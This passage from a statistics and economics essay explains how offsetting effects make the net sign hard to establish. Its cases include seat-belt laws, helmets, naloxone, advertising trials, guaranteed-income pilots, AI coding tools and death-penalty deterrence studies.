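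Lasting improvements are a better test, and they count against the theory. US road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.17 in 2017, and the rates per person, per licensed driver and per registered vehicle also fell. Wilde could answer that Americans had come to want less risk. But Vrolix reports that critics complain the theory doesn't explain how to measure the target level of risk. If researchers can infer a change in the target only from a change in deaths, no record of deaths could prove the theory wrong.

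### Seat-belt laws

Seat belt laws have produced the largest body of evidence, and for years the results were confusing. Wearing a belt cuts the risk of death in the front seats by 40 to 50 per cent, so the direct effect was never in doubt. Britain's law took effect on 31 January 1983. Andrew Harvey and James Durbin examined monthly casualties from 1969 to 1984 and estimated that the law cut casualties among car drivers by 23 per cent, but that pedestrian deaths rose by 7.8 per cent and cyclist deaths by 13.4 per cent. They cautioned that other changes might explain the increases. In American states, William Evans and John Graham found about 8 per cent fewer deaths among car occupants. In states where police could fine unbelted drivers only after stopping them for something else, Evans and Graham also found increases of 8.7 per cent for pedestrians and 14.3 per cent for cyclists.

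Some researchers even found that belts went with more deaths inside cars. In 2003 Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, showed how this could happen. They had figures on belt use for American states from 1983 to 1997, mostly from observers who watched cars at junctions, and they estimated how deaths per mile change when belt use rises by 1 per cent. They did so in three ways:

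| Comparison | Change in occupants' deaths | Change in other people's deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| States with one another | +0.11% | +0.16% |
| Each state with itself over time | −0.05% | −0.12% |
| Only the changes in belt use that laws produced | −0.13% | −0.04% |

In the top row, higher belt use is associated with more deaths both inside and outside cars. Drivers are more likely to buckle up where the roads are dangerous, so belt use can be correlated with deaths even if belts save lives. Comparing each state with itself removes lasting differences between states, but it doesn't solve the problem if people buckle up because their own state's roads are getting worse. The bottom row therefore uses only the increases in belt use that resulted from new laws. In these estimates, belts save occupants' lives and have no statistically significant effect on deaths among people outside the car.

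The estimate for people outside cars is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.12. Its confidence interval runs from a fall in deaths of about 0.28 per cent to a rise of about 0.20 per cent, so it doesn't rule out some risk compensation. The net sign is much more certain, because about 35,000 occupants died each year and only about 5,000 others. At the least favourable end of both intervals, a 1 per cent rise in belt use would still save about 14 occupants a year and kill about 10 other people. With the central estimates, it would save about 47 occupants and 2 others.

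Belts also saved fewer lives than the government had expected. Cohen and Einav calculated that raising belt use from 68 to 90 per cent would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the official estimate was 5,536. Such a gap can arise even if nobody drives any differently, although it is often taken as evidence of reckless driving. Cautious people are more likely to obey a belt law, and if the people who crash most are the last to buckle up, the law will save fewer lives than expected from crash tests.

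*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) reproduced these results and added 22 years of data. Strong laws, which let police stop a driver solely for not wearing a belt, were associated with 5 to 9 per cent fewer occupant deaths. Weaker laws had smaller effects, which depended on the statistical method. Deaths outside cars did not change in the main analyses, but they rose when a state moved from a weak law to a strong one in three of four versions that gave populous states more weight. The sign of strong laws' effect on total deaths is therefore settled, but these laws could still slightly increase deaths among pedestrians and cyclists.

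### Racing drivers

Weather, drink and bad record-keeping make ordinary crashes hard to study. NASCAR stock-car racing avoids much of this difficulty because the cars are similar, officials enforce the safety rules and everyone can see the crashes. Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, found strong evidence that drivers take more risks in safer cars. Building Speed reports their estimate that a 10 per cent improvement in safety produces about 2 per cent more reckless driving. If accidents rise in proportion, injuries fall by about 8 per cent (0.9 × 1.02 = 0.918), so the extra recklessness offsets about a fifth of the safety gain.

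A later rule required drivers to wear a device that holds the head and neck in place in a crash. Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, compared races and found that the rule led to more accidents on the track and put spectators and pit crews at greater risk. Serious injuries to drivers almost disappeared, according to a passage from the paper quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023).

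The device's net effect is clearly good for drivers but probably bad for people beside the track, who face more crashes and get no protection from it. Whether the total number of people hurt rose or fell depends on how often a crash injures a bystander, which crash counts don't measure.

Racing is also where we should most expect risk compensation. The drivers are experts who know what equipment they are wearing, and a risky pass can win them a race, while it saves a commuter only a minute or two. The studies show that people sometimes respond to protection by taking more risks, but the size of the response may not carry over to ordinary roads.

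### Bicycle helmets

A helmet protects the head in a fall, but it could also make a cyclist bolder, or lead drivers to pass closer because the cyclist looks safer. A law that requires helmets could put people off cycling. Researchers have tested each of these possibilities.

In a laboratory experiment reported in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) told participants that they were testing an eye tracker, which was mounted on a bicycle helmet for some and a baseball cap for others. The helmet group scored significantly higher on measures of risk taking, although nothing in the task could have hurt them. Gamble and Walker suggest that the helmet unconsciously brought safety to mind. The experiment did not test whether people who ride every day would take more risks in traffic when wearing a helmet.

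The findings on road safety are mixed. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations*, a study of Israeli drivers, summarises earlier work on bicycle helmets. One team found that helmets made no difference to cyclists' speed, while another found that men rode faster with a helmet and women did not. In a survey, cyclists who always wore a helmet reported more risky situations than those who never did. The survey can't show whether the helmet or the risk came first, because people who ride in heavy traffic have more reason to buy a helmet.

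Walker, the only cyclist in his study, measured how closely drivers passed him and argued that they behave differently around cyclists in helmets. *Bicycle Helmet Wearing Is Not Associated with Close Motor Vehicle Passing* reanalysed his data and found no link between helmets and close passes. How far he rode from the kerb mattered more.

*Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention* reviewed meta-analyses, including one in which Jake Olivier and Prudence Creighton adjusted for possible risk compensation and got almost the same estimate of the helmet's benefit. The review concludes that the reduction in deaths and serious injuries probably outweighs any change in behaviour, though it is still unclear whether that change helps or harms. Much of this evidence comes from people who had already crashed, so it can show how well a helmet protects in a crash but not whether helmets lead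 to more crashes.

If a helmet prevents 60 per cent of serious head injuries in a crash, cyclists would have to crash more than two and a half times as often before wearing one increased their serious head injuries. Nothing in the studies of speed or passing distance suggests an increase that large, so wearing a helmet almost certainly reduces head injuries overall. The effect of helmet laws on health as a whole is less certain, because people who give up cycling lose exercise. *Bicycle helmets are associated with fewer and less severe head injuries*, a Norwegian hospital study, cites evidence that any fall in cycling after a law shrinks over time.

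### Naloxone

Naloxone can save a person's life by reversing an opioid overdose, and American states have passed laws that make it easier for drug users and their families to get. But people who expect to be revived may use more, or use stronger drugs. Economists call this moral hazard, a term that originally described people who take less care once they have insurance.

*The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations* (Doleac and Mukherjee, 2018) compared states that passed naloxone access laws at different times. It reported more opioid-related emergency visits and thefts, no overall reduction in deaths, and a 14 per cent rise in opioid deaths in the Midwest. Mother Jones' *A New Study Says Naloxone Might Cause More Opioid Deaths. I'm Skeptical* (2018) objected that the Midwestern chart had only 12 points, which fluctuated from month to month. The abstract of the 2022 version, *The Effects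 of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime*, keeps the findings on visits and theft and reports "no net measurable reduction" in deaths.

Rees, Sabia and colleagues (2019), in *With a Little Help from My Friends*, found nearly the opposite. In death records from 1999 to 2014, the laws were associated with 9 to 10 per cent fewer opioid deaths, with most of the reduction in states that acted before 2011. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the same team reported a 13 per cent fall in opioid deaths where the law removed criminal liability for possessing naloxone, and much smaller, statistically insignificant effects elsewhere. They found little evidence that the laws increased the recreational use of prescription painkillers.

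Emergency visits are a poor measure of risk taking. Someone who would have died at home may now survive and go to hospital, so a law can increase visits by saving lives, even if nobody takes more drugs. A rise in visits with no fall in deaths is harder to explain this way, so the disagreement over deaths matters.

The claim about visits has since weakened. Alexeev (2026), in *A closer look at Doleac and Mukherjee (2022)*, reports that the original paper used wrong dates for the laws, Google search data of unverifiable origin and invalid statistical tests. After correcting these problems, Alexeev finds that the laws did not increase emergency admissions. *Replication Study Refutes Naloxone “Moral Hazard” Paper*, published by Filter, an outlet that supports harm reduction, adds that 15 states lacked admissions data for some quarters and that figures for 10 others didn't match those in the original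 paper.

Alexeev's result removes the main evidence that naloxone makes people more reckless. It doesn't show how many lives the laws save, because it concerns admissions, not deaths. Access laws probably do no net harm and prevent somewhere between too few deaths to detect and roughly a tenth of opioid deaths. The benefit probably varies with what the law allows and with when and where a state passed it.

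### Drugs that prevent HIV

People at high risk of HIV can take pills that greatly reduce their chance of catching it, but the pills do not protect against gonorrhoea or syphilis. If people who take the pills use condoms less, HIV infections can fall while these other infections rise.

Suppose 1,000 people would have 50 new HIV infections and 300 cases of gonorrhoea in a year without HIV-prevention pills. If the pills block 90 per cent of HIV transmission and people's exposure to both infections then rises by 30 per cent, HIV infections fall to 50 × 0.1 × 1.3 = 6.5 and gonorrhoea cases rise to 390. These figures are invented, but with pills that effective, exposure would have to rise tenfold before HIV infections returned to their old level.

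The sign of the effect on HIV is therefore not in serious doubt for people who take the pills as prescribed. The sign for other infections is harder to establish, because clinics regularly test people on the pills and so find infections that would otherwise go unnoticed. Reaching a single verdict also requires deciding how many cases of gonorrhoea, which antibiotics usually cure, are as bad as one lifelong HIV infection.

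### When people compensate, and who pays

James Hedlund, a traffic-safety researcher whose work Vrolix summarises, proposed four conditions for risk compensation. People must notice the measure, it must affect them, they must have something to gain by changing their behaviour, and they must be free to change it. NASCAR's head restraint meets all four. An energy-absorbing steering column fails the first, because most drivers don't know it is there.

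Adrian Lund and Brian O'Neill drew a related distinction between devices that prevent crashes and devices that protect people during them. Drivers can feel better brakes every time they slow down, but they don't notice an airbag until a crash. Drivers with anti-lock brakes tend to follow the car in front more closely, and a 1997 study found more compensation for these brakes than for airbags. By the same reasoning, systems that steer or brake for the driver are more likely than stronger car bodies to encourage risk-taking, since drivers can learn from every trip how much the system will do for them.

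Critics of risk compensation conclude that full offset is rare and that evidence for large offsets is weak. The cases above mostly support them. The best reply is that totals can hide a transfer of risk from protected people to unprotected ones. At the unfavourable end of Cohen and Einav's interval, raising belt use from 68 to 90 per cent would kill nearly 300 more people a year outside cars. There are too few deaths outside cars to measure the effect more precisely, so failing to find this harm isn't good evidence that it is absent.

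Counting only deaths also leaves out what drivers gain from taking more risk. Henderson points out that driving faster saves time, so a safety device could still leave drivers better off even if faster driving cancelled out its effect on deaths. Pedestrians face faster cars without saving any time. The same split could arise elsewhere, for instance if AI developers use safety gains to move faster and other people bear the added risk. For cars, at least, governments can require seat belts to protect drivers and enforce lower speeds where people walk to protect pedestrians.

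## Why don't more data settle the sign?

Every extra participant makes an estimate more precise, so researchers who keep collecting data should eventually learn which of two opposing effects is larger. But when the effects nearly cancel, finding the net sign can take a hundred times as many participants as detecting either effect alone.

### How many people a trial needs

Suppose, with invented figures, that a pay rise adds 10 minutes to the average working week through the substitution effect and removes 9 through the income effect, so people work 1 minute more on average. The standard deviation of individual working weeks, which measures how far they typically are from the average, is 50 minutes. An employer gives the rise to one randomly chosen group and compares its average week with that of a second group of the same size that doesn't get it.

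With n people in each group, the standard error of the difference is 50 × √(2/n). The result is significant if the estimate lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Since estimates scatter around the true effect, a trial has an 80 per cent chance of passing that mark only if the true effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero. This chance of detecting a real effect is the trial's power. Rearranging gives the usual formula, which *Statistical primer*, a guide for medical researchers, sets out in full:

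n per group = 2 × 2.8² × (standard deviation / effect)²

Because the effect is squared, halving it quadruples the sample. The employer could run three trials:

| Trial | Effect in minutes | People per group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay rise, minus a fixed sum that cancels the gain in income | +10 | 393 |
| Fixed payment, with no pay rise | −9 | 485 |
| Ordinary pay rise | +1 | about 39,200 |

The first two trials, which isolate the substitution and income effects, need fewer than 1,800 people together, while the trial of an ordinary pay rise needs about 78,500. A field can therefore demonstrate both mechanisms many times over on a budget too small for one good test of the net sign.

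Many fields struggle to collect even the smaller samples. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of research on teaching health workers in which the median study had 25 participants. Fewer than 1 per cent of the studies had 80 per cent power to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which is the size of the substitution effect in the example and ten times the net effect.

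### Measuring each effect and subtracting

One might try to avoid the huge trial by measuring each component well and taking the difference. If the employer puts 1,250 people in each group of the first two trials, the standard error of each estimate is 2 minutes. If the estimates equal the true effects, both effects are clear, since +10 minutes is five standard errors from zero and −9 minutes is four and a half.

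Their sum is much less certain. Either estimate may be too high or too low, and errors in one trial are independent of errors in the other, so they sometimes cancel and sometimes reinforce each other. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8

The employer's estimate of the net effect is 1 minute with a standard error of 2.8, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −4.5 to +6.5. The net effect is nine or ten times smaller than the two effects subtracted to get it, and its standard error is larger than either of theirs.

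If the employer had put all 5,000 people from these two trials into one trial of an ordinary pay rise, the standard error would have been 1.4, half that from subtracting one trial's result from the other's. To reach 80 per cent power by subtraction, the employer would need about 314,000 people, four times as many as for a direct test.

The same problem arises for the worker in the pay example, whose substitution elasticity was 0.53 and whose income elasticity was −0.47. If economists estimated each with a standard error of 0.1, her net elasticity of about 0.07 would have a standard error of 0.14. Published estimates of the substitution effect vary so widely that even a standard error of 0.1 would be hard to achieve.

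Subtraction works well when one effect is much larger than the other. If the income effect in the invented example removed 2 minutes instead of 9, the same two trials would give a net effect of 8 minutes with a standard error of 2.8, and the sign would be clear. Measuring the components was enough for bicycle helmets and head injuries because the protection is large and any extra risk-taking seems small. Subtraction can also help when researchers can measure the components more precisely than the total, for example by counting only the causes of death that a drug affects.

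### Significant results with the wrong sign

Suppose the employer tests an ordinary pay rise with 393 people per group, because that number was enough to detect the substitution effect. The standard error is 3.57 minutes, so the estimate has to be at least 7 minutes in either direction to be significant. The true effect is 1 minute, so any significant estimate will be at least seven times the size of the true effect, and some will have the wrong sign.

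Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call a significant estimate with the wrong sign a type S error. They define the type S error rate as the share of significant results that have the wrong sign. If D is the true effect, s the standard error and Φ(x) the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, then for a positive D:

chance of a significant negative result = Φ(−1.96 − D/s)

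chance of a significant positive result = 1 − Φ(1.96 − D/s)

The type S error rate is the chance of a significant result with the wrong sign divided by the chance of any significant result. For the employer, D/s is 1/3.57, or 0.28, so the chance of a significant negative result is Φ(−2.24), about 1.25 per cent, and the chance of a significant positive one is about 4.65 per cent. If 10,000 employers ran this trial, about 590 would get a significant result, and about 125 of those, or 21 per cent, would wrongly conclude that a pay rise makes people work less.

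Larger trials make this error rarer. The table gives the results for the same true effect of 1 minute. The exaggeration is the average absolute value of the significant estimates divided by the true effect.

| People per group | Power | Significant results with the wrong sign | Exaggeration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 393 | 6% | 21% | 8.4 times |
| 5,000 | 17% | 0.9% | 2.5 times |
| 20,000 | 52% | under 0.01% | 1.4 times |
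| 39,200 | 80% | about one in a million | 1.1 times |

Jaksic, Perneger and Combescure (2026), in *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses*, found the same pattern in simulated clinical trials, where wrong signs became common only when power fell below about 10 per cent. Most studies of a single strong effect have more power than that. A study of two effects that nearly cancel can easily have less, even with a sample more than large enough to detect either effect alone.

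The middle rows show a more common problem. With 5,000 people per group, wrong signs are rare, but five trials in six find nothing significant and the sixth reports an effect two and a half times its true size. A reader would probably conclude that the experts disagree, although every trial was sound and measured the same 1-minute effect. If journals prefer significant results, the exaggerated estimates will also be the easiest to find.

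Gelman and Carlin apply their method to a published claim that attractive parents have more daughters. In a survey of 2,972 people, 56 per cent of the most attractive parents' first children were girls, against 48 per cent for everyone else. The gap of 8 percentage points was statistically significant, with a standard error of 3.3. But other influences on the sex of babies, such as the parents' age, usually shift the proportion by about a point or less. If the true gap were 1 point, 19 per cent of significant results from such a survey would have the wrong sign. If it were 0.1 points, 46 per cent would, and a proper test would need at least a million parents.

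### Advertising: very large trials, wide intervals

The sign of an advert's net effect on the firm should be relatively easy to settle. Advertisers can run far larger trials than most social scientists can. The net effect is the extra profit from sales minus the cost of showing the advert, and the firm knows that cost exactly, which removes one source of error.

Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 randomised trials of online adverts for large American retailers and financial firms. The campaigns cost $2.8 million in total, and the median one reached more than a million people. Even so, the median confidence interval for the return on ad spending was about 100 percentage points wide. An interval that wide could run from a loss of 40 per cent to a profit of 60 per cent.

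Spending varies enormously from shopper to shopper. In a typical campaign the firm spent 14 cents per person and kept half of each extra dollar of sales, so it needed 28 cents of extra sales per person to break even and 35 cents to earn a 25 per cent return. During the campaign the average person spent $7 with the firm, but the standard deviation was $75, because most people bought nothing and a few bought a lot.

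Suppose the firm runs a trial on 2 million people and shows the advert to half of them. The standard error is 75 × √(2/1,000,000), or about 11 cents. An effect of 35 cents is 3.3 standard errors from zero, so the firm can be fairly confident that the adverts increased sales. But 35 cents is only 7 cents above the break-even point, which is less than one standard error. The firm would need about 36 million people to distinguish a 25 per cent return from breaking even with 80 per cent power.

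Only 3 of the 25 trials could reliably distinguish a 50 per cent return from breaking even, and none could do so for a 10 per cent return. To detect a 10 per cent return, the most powerful trial would have had to be seven times larger, and the median retail trial 61 times larger. The published version of the paper, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), still reports that the median confidence interval for the return was over 100 percentage points wide.

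Lewis and Rao also describe a trial by eBay's researchers that cost tens of millions of dollars. Its best estimate was that paid search adverts lost 68 per cent of what eBay spent on them, but the interval around that estimate extended to a 16 per cent profit. The trial varied the adverts by region, which gives less precise estimates than varying them by person.

Better statistics help a little. Controlling for each person's past purchases can remove up to half of the variance in sales, but removing half reduces the standard error by only 29 per cent, as much as doubling the sample would.

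Using all the sales records without random assignment would make things worse. In one of Lewis and Rao's examples, an advert costs half a cent per viewer and each sale brings $30 of profit, so one extra sale per 6,000 viewers pays for it. Suppose the firm shows the advert mostly to likely customers, whose chance of buying is already one percentage point higher than other people's. A simple comparison of viewers with non-viewers would then overstate the advert's effect by about 60 sales per 6,000 viewers, 60 times the number needed to break even, and more records would not correct this error.

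These results come from well-known firms with established products. The return may be easier to measure for a small firm or a new product, because a successful advert can multiply its sales.

### Guaranteed income: thirty trials, two signs

Unconditional payments have no substitution effect, but they can still both raise and lower employment. The income effect lowers it, while the money can raise it by covering childcare, a car repair or a training course that makes a job possible.

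The February 2026 review of American pilots by Corinth and Mayhew, of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, covers 30 randomised trials that reported employment. The average effect across these trials, +0.8 percentage points, seemed to conflict with the Texas and Illinois trial by Vivalt and colleagues, which found a fall in employment. But across the four pilots with at least 500 recipients, including the Texas and Illinois trial, the payments reduced employment by an average of 3.2 points.

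The 30 individual results range from −18.9 to +20.0 points. Thirteen are positive, fifteen are negative and two are zero. Chance could produce much of this spread. About half of the participants had jobs at the start. At that employment rate, a pilot of median size, with 151 recipients and 175 people in the control group, has a standard error of about 5.5 points if everyone answers the final survey, and about 7 points if 37 per cent drop out, which was the average. The standard deviation of the 30 results is 8.4 points.

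The average of +0.8 gives each pilot equal weight, so 100 people in Columbia, South Carolina, count as much as 3,202 in Los Angeles. Weighting each result by its number of recipients changes the average to roughly −0.4. Neither average is distinguishable from zero. The equal-weight average has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so its interval runs from about −2 to +4. Corinth and Mayhew doubt that anyone can credibly pool pilots that differ so much, and don't offer a single best estimate.

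The four large pilots are better evidence than the 26 small ones because chance affects them less. Three of them found that employment fell by 4 to 5 percentage points, and the fourth, in Chelsea, Massachusetts, found almost no change. A small fall in employment is therefore the most likely effect of payments like these. But detecting a fall of 3 points with 80 per cent power takes about 4,300 people per group, unless researchers reduce the noise with other data about the participants. None of the 30 pilots paid that many people.

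More participants would not solve the other problems. The Los Angeles pilot, the largest, lost 55 per cent of its original sample. Suppose payments have no effect, and 53 per cent of people in each group have jobs. If 37 per cent of recipients stop answering surveys, and 58 per cent of those who stop are employed, perhaps because they are busy, then only 50 per cent of the remaining recipients have jobs. If control group members stop answering at random, the payments will seem to reduce employment by 3 percentage points. Adding participants would not reduce this error.

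All the pilots also ran at least partly during the pandemic or soon after it. The government was sending most households cheques of up to $1,400 a person, parents received a larger tax credit, and unemployment and then prices rose sharply. An extra $500 a month may affect people differently in those conditions. Landry (2024), in *Guaranteed Income Pilot Report*, adds that a small, short pilot is a poor guide to a large, permanent programme, though the report's publisher, the Jain Family Institute, supports guaranteed income.

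The Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) draws a much firmer conclusion from much the same pilots. It reviews more than 40 of them and concludes that cash strengthens employment. The organisation advocates guaranteed income and funded some early pilots. Several of the memo's figures compare the same people before and after the payments. In Seattle, for example, the share with jobs rose from 37 to 66 per cent, but without a control group we can't tell how many would have found work anyway as the economy recovered. The memo reports that full-time work in the Ithaca pilot rose by 10 points, while Corinth and Mayhew record no effect there on the share of people with any job. Both could be true if some participants moved from part-time to full-time work.

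### Can we ignore a net effect this small?

If an effect is so small that a trial of thousands of people can't detect it, perhaps its sign doesn't matter. The statistician John Tukey, quoted in *How large should the next study be*, held that any two treatments differ in some decimal place, so the useful question is which way the difference goes, but that doesn't mean every such difference is worth finding.

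*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, a critique of Gelman and Carlin, argues that researchers should test whether an effect exceeds the smallest size that matters, rather than whether it is exactly zero. For the employer this is often the better question. With 5,000 people per group, the standard error is 1 minute, and an estimate of 1 minute has an interval from about −1 to +3. An employer who doesn't care about changes of less than 5 minutes a week can stop there. The sign is still unknown, but the trial used only about an eighth of the people needed to determine it.

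Ignoring a small effect is riskier when it applies to many people. In a country with 100 million adults, a change of 1 percentage point in employment is a million jobs. A trial needs about 39,000 people per group to detect a change that small, and the 30 American pilots had about 10,800 recipients in total. Lewis and Rao cite industry estimates that American advertising brings in $173 billion a year. None of their trials could have distinguished an average loss of 10 per cent from breaking even, but a loss of that size would waste about $17 billion a year.

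A small effect also matters when the outcome is death. A drug might prevent 10 fatal strokes and cause 9 fatal bleeds a year for every 100,000 people who take it. If 50 million people took it, it would prevent a net 500 deaths a year, but with the two figures reversed it would cause a net 500 deaths. If 100 in every 100,000 people would otherwise die each year, a one-year trial that counted all deaths would need about 156 million people per group. If strokes and bleeds account for 20 of those 100 deaths, counting only them would reduce this to about 31 million, still far more than any trial could enroll.

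A small average can also hide large opposite effects on different people, as in Elster's example of opinion polls. This could happen with pay, because the income effect is stronger for people who work long hours. Suppose half of the employer's staff are part-timers who would work 10 minutes more after a pay rise, and half are full-timers who would work 8 minutes less. The average change is still +1 minute.

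In that case the employer needs 393 people per group to detect the part-timers' response and about 610 per group to detect the full-timers'. Separate trials would need about 2,000 people in all, compared with 78,500 to detect the average, and their results would be more useful. However, the employer has to choose the division in advance, because someone who tries 20 ways of dividing the staff, such as by age, department or commute, should expect about one significant difference by chance even if everyone responds in the same way.

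## Do the studies measure the same effect?

Every study has a target quantity, the exact effect it estimates, which is defined by the people studied, the period, the outcome and what is held fixed. Studies that seem to conflict often differ in one of these respects. For example, an employer may run a trial to estimate how a pay rise changes her staff's hours over several months, while a researcher who follows a different firm for ten years may get the opposite sign, and both can be right. A larger trial would make the employer's estimate more precise, but larger samples will not bring the two results together.

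### One tool, opposite signs

Suppose an AI tool saves 60 per cent of programmers 2 hours a week but takes 3 hours a week from the other 40 per cent, who work on complicated software and have to correct most of what the tool writes. The average saving is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0 hours, so a large trial on a random sample of programmers would show no average effect.

A natural experiment usually changes the behaviour of only some people. Say a price cut attracts new users to a tool, and 90 per cent of them save 2 hours while the rest lose 3. A study of the price cut would estimate an average saving of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5 hours. Now say a company makes the tool compulsory. This changes the behaviour of people who had avoided it, often for good reason. If only 30 per cent of them benefit, the estimate is an average loss of 1.5 hours. Each estimate is a local average treatment effect, which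 is the average effect on the people whose behaviour the event changed. Both are correct for their own groups, and the sign changes when the share who benefit passes 60 per cent.

The length of a study can also change the sign. If programmers lose 3 hours a week during their first four weeks with the tool and then save 1 hour a week, they are 12 hours behind after a month and 36 hours ahead after a year.

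Studies can also disagree because they measure different outcomes. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from 718 firms to compare early adopters of AI tools with firms that adopted them later or not at all. After firms adopted AI agents, which can carry out long coding tasks with little supervision, their programmers added 30 per cent more lines of code. The number of finished work items rose by a small and statistically insignificant amount, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12 per cent. Much of the extra code stalled in review, where colleagues took longer and asked for more revisions. Researchers could therefore report a large gain or none, depending on whether they counted lines of code or finished work. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes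 in research on AI coding assistants, though a typical study used only five. The same problem arises in road safety, where a device can reduce deaths inside cars while pedestrian deaths rise.

Researchers also differ in what they hold fixed. Suppose the tool shortens every task by 10 per cent and programmers respond by taking on 20 per cent more tasks. Total working time then rises by 8 per cent, because 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. A researcher who fixes the list of tasks will conclude that the tool saves time, while one who records weekly hours will conclude that it makes people work longer. Similarly, the worker in the pay example had an elasticity of +0.07 with her other income held fixed and −0.11 when that income rose with her earnings.

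### Data that can't give the sign

Even when researchers agree on which quantity to estimate, their data may not determine its sign. Suppose half of a country's towns run a job-training scheme. In those towns, 30 per cent of unemployed people find work within six months, compared with 20 per cent in the other towns. The scheme might help people by teaching them skills, or hold them back by taking time away from their job search. The government wants to know how the national job-finding rate would differ if every town had the scheme instead of none.

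The answer depends on two rates that nobody has observed. One is how the towns with the scheme would have done without it, and the other is how the remaining towns would have done with it. In 1990 the economist Charles Manski worked out what we can still conclude if we assume only that each missing rate lies between 0 and 1:

rate if every town had the scheme: from 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15 to 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65

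rate if no town had it: from 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10 to 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.60

The lowest possible effect is therefore 0.15 − 0.60 = −0.45, and the highest is 0.65 − 0.10 = +0.55.

This range always has a width of 1. If a share p of towns has the scheme, the first rate is uncertain by 1 − p and the second by p, which add up to 1. The range also always contains zero, because the scheme might make no difference anywhere. The towns with it might have reached 30 per cent without it, the others might have stayed at 20 per cent with it, and no record of what happened can rule this out. Unlike a confidence interval, Manski's range does not reflect chance, so records of every jobseeker over a century would leave it just as wide.

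The sign has to come from assumptions about the missing rates:

| Assumption | Possible effect of the scheme |
| --- | --- |
| None | −0.45 to +0.55 |
| Towns with the scheme would do at least as well as the others under the same policy | −0.45 to +0.10 |
| The scheme never makes anyone less likely to find work | 0 to +0.55 |
| Both of these | 0 to +0.10 |
| The two groups of towns would do equally well under the same policy | +0.10 |

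Only the last row gives a definite positive effect. A randomised trial would justify the assumption behind it. Without one, researchers have to argue for the assumption, because towns that choose to run a training scheme may have better councils or more employers looking for staff. Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" holds that stronger assumptions make conclusions less believable. He therefore recommends partial identification, which means reporting the range of effects that the data and stated assumptions allow, even if it includes both positive and negative effects.

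### Does the death penalty reduce murder?

The death penalty could deter murders if would-be killers fear execution more than a long prison term. It could also increase murders if executions weaken respect for life and make deadly revenge seem acceptable, which researchers call brutalisation. Donohue and Wolfers (2006), in *Uses and Abuses of Empirical Evidence in the Death Penalty Debate*, note that it could also increase murders because someone who already faces execution has little to lose by killing a witness. All of these effects are probably small in the United States, where states executed 65 of the 3,374 prisoners on death row in 2003, a year with 16,503 homicides.

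In 1975 the economist Isaac Ehrlich estimated that each execution prevented about eight murders. The US government's lawyer cited the estimate to the Supreme Court, which allowed executions to resume in 1976 after a four-year halt. Passell and Taylor then showed that Ehrlich's result depended on the years 1963 to 1969, when murders rose as executions came to an end, and that it disappeared in data from 1935 to 1962. Canada has not executed anyone since 1962, yet its murder rate and the American one rose and fell largely together for decades, so something other than executions was probably driving both.

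Around 2003, a new group of studies again reported that executions strongly deterred murder. Hashem Dezhbakhsh, Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd used county records from 1977 to 1996 and estimated that each execution saved 18 lives. Because a high murder rate can lead a state to execute more people, they used only the differences in punishment that they could trace to police payrolls, court spending, prison admissions and the Republican share of the presidential vote. Rubin told a Senate committee in 2006 that almost all modern studies find deterrence, according to a later paper by Donohue and Wolfers.

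Donohue and Wolfers obtained the team's data and reproduced the estimate. They then changed one thing at a time in the team's preferred model:

| Change | Lives per execution |
| --- | --- |
| None | 18 saved |
| One variable for the Republican vote instead of one for each election | 18 lost |
| Leave out Texas | 42 lost |
| Leave out California | 29 lost |
| Use only police, courts and prisons to predict punishment | 52 lost |
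| Use only the Republican vote to predict punishment | 289 saved |

In principle, the last two rows could both be right, because police budgets and election results might change punishment in different states, just as a price cut and a company order bring different programmers to a tool. But 289 lives per execution is hard to believe, and the same method produced large apparent effects of executions in states and years that had no death penalty. The four factors must therefore be linked to murder other than through executions, which undermines the estimates. The original team had also treated neighbouring counties and successive years as independent evidence. After correcting for this, Donohue and Wolfers found that the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 82 extra murders per execution to 119 lives saved. They were confident the true effect was not large, but unsure of its sign.

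*Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (US National Research Council, 2012) concluded that the research was "not informative" about whether capital punishment lowers murder rates, raises them or leaves them unchanged. It advised policymakers not to use the studies. It did not conclude that the effect was zero, and it warned against reading statistically insignificant results that way.

One of the committee's main criticisms was that the studies did not isolate how much execution deters murder beyond the effect of prison. This is the useful comparison because a state that abolishes the death penalty still punishes murderers, usually with a long prison term. None of the studies measured how severe the prison sentences were. If states that execute more people also imprison murderers for longer, the longer sentences could account for any fall in murders. The committee also distinguished the effects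 of having a death-penalty law, of using it more often, and of a single execution on murders in the following weeks. These effects could easily have different signs.

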